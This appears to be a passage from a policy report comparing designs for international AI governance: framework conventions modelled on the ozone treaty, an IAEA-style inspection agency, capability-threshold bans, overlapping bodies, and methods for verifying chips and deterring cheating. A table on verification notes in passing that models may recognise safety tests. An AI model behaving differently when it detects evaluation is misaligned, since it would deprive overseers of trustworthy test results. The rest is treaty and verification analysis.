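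Critics of fragmentation expect states to choose whichever forum has the weakest requirements. If three agreements required governments to report a dangerous incident within a day, within a week, or whenever they consider it appropriate, a government could join only the last and still claim to support international cooperation on AI. Similarly, a developer that points to one voluntary declaration may escape questions about why it did not sign a stricter one. Separate American-led and Chinese-led forums could also produce incompatible tests, making a safety finding from one meaningless in the other.

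There is some sign of this. Trump rejects global rules while accepting "minimum guardrails" that he and Xi have not defined, and China offers its own organisation alongside the UN's. But choosing a weak forum does harm only if the state would otherwise have joined a stronger one, and the United States would probably not have accepted strict rules even if the UN had been the only forum. For the two leading powers, fragmentation seems to result from the deadlock more than it causes it.

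Rhodes and Kemp noted that poorer states already struggle to attend every forum. These states may end up signing texts that larger delegations wrote. If forums used the same definition of an incident and accepted one another's test results, these states would have much less work to do. It would also be easier to see when a government had chosen the weakest commitment available.

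## What kind of treaty or institution could work?

Governments that want a binding agreement on AI can borrow from older treaties, but those treaties have very different records. The members of the ozone treaty have eliminated nearly all the chemicals it covers. The treaty against biological weapons did not stop the Soviet Union, one of its three official custodians, from running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the difference came from what members could check and what they lost by cheating or staying out.

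### What an agreement would have to do

Fisher and Sandberg treat catastrophic risks as complex networks and ask what any attempt to govern them must account for. They stress that a small change in one part of a network can grow as it spreads, and that the whole network can change abruptly with little or no warning.

A treaty on AI would need a way to detect problems early, wherever they start. Its members would need to be able to revise the rules within months, because the danger could change during years of negotiation. If one member or office failed, the rest should still be able to function. LaForge draws similar lessons from complexity theory and adds that an AI body would need authority across borders, safeguards against a few actors gaining too much power, and scientific expertise that improves as fast as AI does.

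Two more conditions are specific to the present race. The agreement has to include the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, and each has to be able to check that the other is complying, or neither will restrain itself for long.

Under these conditions, national laws and voluntary declarations would not be enough on their own. A treaty with a fixed list of rules would soon be out of date. A private understanding between Washington and Beijing would cover most of the leading developers, but other countries would have no say in it and might get no warning of an accident.

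### A framework convention with later protocols

A framework convention first sets principles and creates institutions, usually regular meetings, a secretariat and a scientific body. Members then negotiate protocols with specific duties, which bind only the states that ratify them. This lets states join before they have agreed on the difficult questions.

On 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked states at the UN General Assembly to explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He wants rigorous testing before release, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He thinks it is too late to call for a halt because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies. He also said that every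 state, including those without advanced models, needs a meaningful stake in the arrangement.

Singapore has proposed an idea without a draft text, but it has hinted at where to begin. Two days before the speech, another Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, named evaluation, incident reporting and communication as common ground between countries with different rules (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). A first protocol could cover any of these.

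IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) reports that, in a separate discussion, Balakrishnan cited the climate agreements as an example of what the UN can do. The ozone agreements are a more encouraging example. In 1985, states adopted a framework convention on the ozone layer that contained almost no specific duties, and they added the Montreal Protocol two years later. Every UN member has since joined the protocol, and together they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls.

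The Montreal Protocol had several advantages. A few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals and could develop substitutes. American officials calculated that the benefits to their own country, mainly fewer skin cancers, far outweighed the cost. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that helped pay for the change. Members can also vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind every member without a new round of ratification.

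Scientists can also detect cheating by measuring the chemicals in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although no country had reported making it. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted.

The 1992 climate convention had few of these advantages. Fossil fuels ran most of the world economy, and substitutes were expensive. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for richer countries, the United States never ratified it, and countries faced no trade penalty for staying out. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, note that the protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. They add that negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement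 considerably so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since 1990, although many rich countries have cut their emissions and the world total might have been higher without the treaties.

Like the ozone chemicals, AI is a dangerous product made by a few companies. But it also resembles fossil fuels, because it is valuable throughout the economy and has no harmless substitute.

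Members of an AI convention could copy the ozone treaty's trade restrictions by selling advanced chips only to one another. The supply chain is narrow enough for this. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print them (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). But Taiwan is not a UN member, so a UN convention would need a special arrangement for the industry's most important factories, and China, which claims Taiwan, would have to accept it.

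### A standards and inspection agency

Balakrishnan also suggested an institution to set common technical standards, and mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as an example. The IAEA publishes safety standards, helps countries use nuclear technology, and sends inspectors to check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. An AI agency could define what counts as an incident, approve test methods and inspect data centres. Poorer countries would have a reason to join if the agency also gave them technical help.

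The inspections support the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. The agency doesn't deserve all the credit, because alliances and the cost of a bomb also discouraged countries from building one.

Its failures are just as relevant. Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material while the government secretly pursued a bomb elsewhere. States responded by agreeing on a stronger inspection protocol in 1997, but it applies only to countries that accept it. North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. In April 2026, Singapore's ambassador told a conference on the NPT that the treaty was under "unprecedented strain" (Gafoor,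 2026, *Statement by Ambassador Burhan Gafoor*).

The NPT's membership terms are the hardest part to copy. They let five countries, including the United States and China, keep their nuclear weapons and choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI agency on the same terms would inspect countries like Brazil and Kenya thoroughly but have little access to the developers that matter most. It would also have to look for model weights, which are much easier to hide than uranium because anyone who has them can copy them in minutes.

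*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, recommends a UN-centred system. It reviews the lessons of nuclear, climate, trade, health, aviation and shipping bodies and concludes that none can simply be copied for AI. That conclusion is sensible, but it leaves open whether the Chinese government would let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

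### A ban above a capability threshold

A treaty could instead forbid certain uses of AI, or AI above a certain level of ability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a complete draft of such a treaty. Parties would agree not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in their territory from doing so. They would also forbid activities that materially advance towards it, because nobody knows how much more progress it would take to create it. The draft contrasts its ban, which has to be strict enough to prevent somebody from creating superintelligence by accident, with the NPT, which tries to contain a threat that already exists.

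The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a state can violate a ban that nobody can check. It opened for signature in 1972 and was the first treaty to outlaw an entire class of weapons, but it did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its secret programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the leak only in 1992.

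Negotiators later spent more than six years designing inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the plan in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would not catch cheats and might expose the secrets of companies and biodefence laboratories. AI companies would probably make the same argument. The convention has still been useful, because no government now openly claims a right to biological weapons, but this doesn't stop a government from running a secret programme.

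The ban on chemical weapons, which does have inspectors, did better. By 2023 its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. But Syria joined in 2013, declared a stockpile and went on using chemical weapons, so even with inspectors the ban worked best on the weapons governments chose to declare.

A ban also has to define what it forbids. In his book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, which Chesterman reviewed in October 2026, Maas doubts that states can ban particular AI techniques, because most also have peaceful uses or aren't tied to a clear harm. He finds that red lines have worked better in the past, though negotiators still have to specify the harm. One red line gaining support would keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Chesterman thinks the world most lacks a red line against AI that people could neither control nor contain.

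A red line about nuclear launches is easy to understand, and a government gives up little by accepting it. A threshold for general ability is much harder to write. The AI system that found the flaw in PHP for researchers could have found it for criminals, just as the same laboratory work can serve a vaccine or a weapon. Developers can train models to stay just below a fixed test score, but if the treaty uses a vaguer phrase, such as "materially advance", each government will interpret it for itself unless the treaty gives someone else the authority to decide what it means.

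### A network of overlapping bodies

States could also build on the institutions they already have. Government testing institutes would agree on methods, a UN panel would assess the science, and smaller groups would make agreements on single subjects such as incident reports or military AI. LaForge favours a proposal for a global AI observatory, which would assess risks, keep a database of incidents and identify thresholds at which the danger becomes unacceptable. It could be a network of regional offices instead of having a single headquarters.

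The closest precedent with real force is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members and was not created by a treaty. It writes standards, reviews how well countries follow them and publishes a list of those with serious weaknesses. Banks are wary of listed countries, so even a government that never joined has a reason to change its laws. An AI network could publish a similar list of countries that let developers release untested models, and cloud companies or insurers could treat those countries as riskier.

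The money-laundering list hurts the countries on it because most countries need access to American and European banks. The countries that most need restraining over AI are the ones others depend on for chips and models, so a bad rating would put little pressure on them. Countries that fear being listed may also pass impressive laws and then fail to apply them.

### How the four designs compare

No design meets all the conditions by itself:

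| Design | Notices trouble early | Revises rules quickly | Includes the US and China | Checks compliance | Survives the failure of one part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | If it has a scientific body | If members can vote on changes | Possible while duties are weak | Only through a protocol | Partly |
| Inspection agency | At declared sites | For technical standards | Unlikely at present | At declared sites | No |
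| Ban above a threshold | No | If experts can move the threshold | Unlikely at present | Not by itself | No |
| Network of bodies | If the bodies share reports | Yes | In some of the bodies | Rarely | If their work overlaps |

The designs are easier to combine than they appear in the table. All states could meet under a convention, while the existing testing institutes wrote the technical standards. A first protocol could require states to report incidents, and a later one could allow inspections of the largest data centres. A ban could be limited to a few uses that nobody wants to defend. This order would start with what the United States and China might accept now, but it risks repeating the experience of the climate convention, which never got far beyond the steps that were easy to agree on.

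### How much inspection is enough?

Suppose a country gains G by secretly breaking an agreement and loses S if the others find out, for instance through sanctions or because its rivals also stop complying. If p is the chance of detection, the country expects to gain

G − pS

Cheating does not pay if this is zero or less, so compliance needs

p ≥ G/S

If the gain G is 1 and the penalty S is 4, a 25% chance of detection is enough. If S falls to 2, the chance must be 50%. If the gain exceeds the penalty, even certain detection is not enough, so a treaty without a serious penalty will fail however good its inspectors are.

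This assumes that the cheat keeps what it gained. If inspectors catch the breach early enough to stop it, the country gains G only when it escapes detection, and the condition becomes

p ≥ G/(G + S)

| Gain from cheating (G) | Penalty (S) | Detection needed if the cheat keeps the gain | Detection needed if inspectors stop the breach in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 20% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 33% |
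| 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | Impossible | 80% |

Early detection matters most when the potential gain is large, as it would be if a government thought a secret lead in AI would last forever. Such a government might disregard sanctions, but it would still care about being detected early enough to be stopped.

Repeated inspections can work even if each one is unlikely to expose a breach. If each visit has a 10% chance, three independent visits have a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³), which is enough in the 25% case. But inspectors who visit only declared sites will miss a breach at a hidden one, as they did in Iraq, however many visits they make.

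A treaty that deters cheating may also fail to stop a government that cheats anyway. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) gives an example in which a detection chance of about 32% deters a country from breaking a pause in AI development. A reckless government that tried anyway would succeed about 68% of the time. A treaty with low odds of detection therefore depends on governments calculating sensibly and roughly agreeing on the stakes.

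Gan, an economist, also shows why an agreement to pause could weaken over time. During a pause, companies stop making their models more capable, but the number of chips keeps growing. A country that cheats in the second year has more computing power than it had in the first, so it needs less time to reach the capability level at which models were frozen, and its rival has less time to respond. Deterring cheating then requires more monitoring. In his model, both countries will accept a pause only while the necessary monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

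In Gan's main example, computing power doubles every six months, and the country behind would at first need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. After two years of the pause, it would need less than six months. Cooperation remains worthwhile for both countries until month 18.9. It lasts until month 25.5 if both also carry out verified safety research, and until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries have no reason to start.

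These inputs are illustrative, and others would give different dates. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years from 2035. In the example, even the cheaper monitoring sustains a pause for only about half that long. The model also suggests that evenly matched rivals are harder to hold to a pause. If the country behind had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement could make a pause sustainable for longer by limiting the production of chips as well as their use.

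### What inspectors can check

Chips are the easiest place to start because they are physical objects, few factories can make the best ones, and a large frontier model needs many thousands of them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, divide the task into controlling the chips in monitored data centres, tracking new chips as they leave the factory, and finding existing chips that are hidden. They think governments could already do the first two, because inspectors could if necessary switch off a monitored data centre and halt production at a factory whose chips they could not track. The search for hidden chips fails as the number needed for a model shrinks.

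Nobody knows where most of the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which located data centres holding about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public information, so governments could find more. It identified the owners of 15.7 million chips. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China as a whole and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners.

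Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 advanced chips, but may miss smaller ones. Even 500,000 chips with no known owner could fill 50 sites of that size. The problem gets worse as developers find ways to train the same model with fewer chips. If the number needed halved every year, a training run that takes 80,000 chips today would take 10,000 in three years, and could fit into a building that satellites might miss.

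Checking what chips do is harder than counting them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that inspectors could immediately visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure they stayed there. Most of the more sophisticated methods needed years of research. The main possibilities look like this:

| What to check | How | Main obstacle |
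|---|---|---|
| Chips at declared sites | Inspectors and cameras | Governments have to let them in |
| New advanced chips | Tracking from the factory | Theft and smuggling |
| Large hidden data centres | Satellites and power records | Deliberate concealment |
| Small hidden data centres | Whistleblowers and intelligence | Few outward signs |
| Whether chips are training a forbidden model | Repeating a sample of the declared work | Both sides must trust the computers that repeat it |
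| Whether a tested model is the real one | Secure hardware that runs only code both sides approve | A determined state may break the security |
| Whether a model is safe | Evaluations | Tests are immature, and models may recognise them |

One promising method would limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links but a slow outside connection can answer users' questions, but it cannot usefully join thousands of others in a large training run. Inspectors would not need to see a company's code. But the method would miss progress that developers make after the initial training.

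Human sources could fill some of the gaps. A hidden data centre needs builders, electricians and researchers, and Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to help verify a wide range of claims. If 50 people know about a breach and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 39%. Each person's chance might be close to zero in a police state, so this method would work better in California than in a Chinese military laboratory.

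Koopmanschap and Barten study only technical means and do not address how governments should respond to a breach, but the calculation above depends as much on the penalty as on detection. The superintelligence draft asks parties to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to stop development in countries outside the agreement. Almost any such measure could be dangerous if a nuclear power objected.

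### One central body or many?

Cihon and colleagues compare a single AI organisation with several separate ones, using the history of trade, environmental and security agreements. A central body has more political weight and costs less than a dozen secretariats. It can also prevent agreements from working against each other. The ozone treaty, for example, long encouraged companies to replace the banned chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Its members didn't agree to reduce these until much later.

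The main drawback of central bodies is that they are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. A later round of trade talks, among 125 parties, took 91 months to cut tariffs by 38%. Central bodies can also be brittle, because the rules that keep them stable make them hard to reform. If a flagship AI organisation failed publicly, governments might be reluctant to try again, and an ineffective one could prevent a better one from being created.

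Cihon and colleagues argue that a collection of bodies is less likely to fail completely, because all of them would have to fail at once. This depends on whether the bodies can replace one another. Suppose each has an independent 20% chance of failing. If five bodies can each do the whole job, the chance that all fail is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. If each does one indispensable part, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, compared with 20% for a single body that does everything.

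Today's arrangements look more like the second case. If the incident channel between the United States and China fails, no other body has the access to replace it. The bodies could also fail together if they relied on the same government for funding. Adding more bodies therefore helps mainly when their work overlaps, even though overlap looks wasteful to the governments that pay for it.

In his book, Maas accepts that AI governance will probably remain a collection of institutions, and he offers ways to make it more effective, coherent and resilient, though no single blueprint. Such a system leaves room for governments to experiment and learn. But according to Chesterman, Maas writes about what "we" should do without explaining why those with power would do it. The UN estimated in 2024 that only the G7 countries had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while more than a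 hundred countries had joined none. Chesterman recalls that when the UN discussed AI governance at a summit that year, governments were unwilling to create an ambitious institution and even less willing to fund one.

In 2020, Cihon and colleagues cautiously concluded that a well-designed central body could be best, but that a badly designed one might be worse than fragmentation. They proposed monitoring whether existing bodies contradicted each other, coordinated, and filled gaps without being told to. Since then, the Paris signatories have shown some coordination by building on earlier texts, but the gap in binding rules for frontier developers remains.

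The choice between one body and several can also differ by task. Inspectors should probably answer to one body, because a developer will not open its laboratories to several teams of foreign inspectors, and each extra team makes a leak more likely. Research on risks benefits from several independent groups that can correct one another. An incident alert should go to many recipients at once, so that no single office can suppress it.

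### Could a strong world body become a danger itself?

Several proposals for AI treaties include kill switches for advanced chips. An agency that knew the location of every such chip and could switch them off would be extremely powerful. If one government gained control of the agency, it could disable a rival's hospitals and power companies or ignore violations by its own developers. Future leaders might also use their control of AI to monitor political opponents everywhere, who would have no foreign country with comparable AI to turn to.

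A more ordinary risk is that companies capture the institution. Cihon and colleagues point to undue corporate influence on the WHO during the 2009 influenza pandemic. A single body gives lobbyists one place to concentrate their efforts. A scattered system is also vulnerable, because only the richest governments and companies can afford to send people to every meeting.

Supporters of an agency can reply that it needs far less power than critics assume. The IAEA owns no nuclear weapons and cannot punish anyone. It inspects, reports what it finds and leaves the response to governments. Member states could likewise forbid an AI agency to develop frontier models, and keep the power to switch off chips on their own territory. They could also require two separate bodies to agree before anyone imposed a penalty.

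These limits can slow the response to a violation. In the nuclear system, serious cases go to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a response. If Gan is right that the time to respond to a secret advance shrinks during a pause, a procedure with several vetoes might finish too late. But a body strong enough to stop a superpower quickly would also be the most dangerous kind to lose control of, so any design will leave some conflict between acting quickly and limiting the body's power.

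Supporters can also point out that power would be concentrated even without such an agency. In June 2026 the US government caused a company to withdraw two models worldwide and did not publish its grounds. An international agency that had to publish its reasons and face an independent court would be easier to hold to account, at least for users outside America. This is a good argument for an agency with modest powers, but it doesn't show that a much stronger one would stay accountable.

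The last protection is the right to leave, which lets members abandon an agency that a rival has captured and gives its managers a reason to behave well. But a government that wants to race can also leave. The NPT requires only three months' notice, while the trailing country in Gan's example would at first need 12 months to catch up. A treaty could require a year's notice and keep inspectors in place throughout, which would give the other members time to respond.
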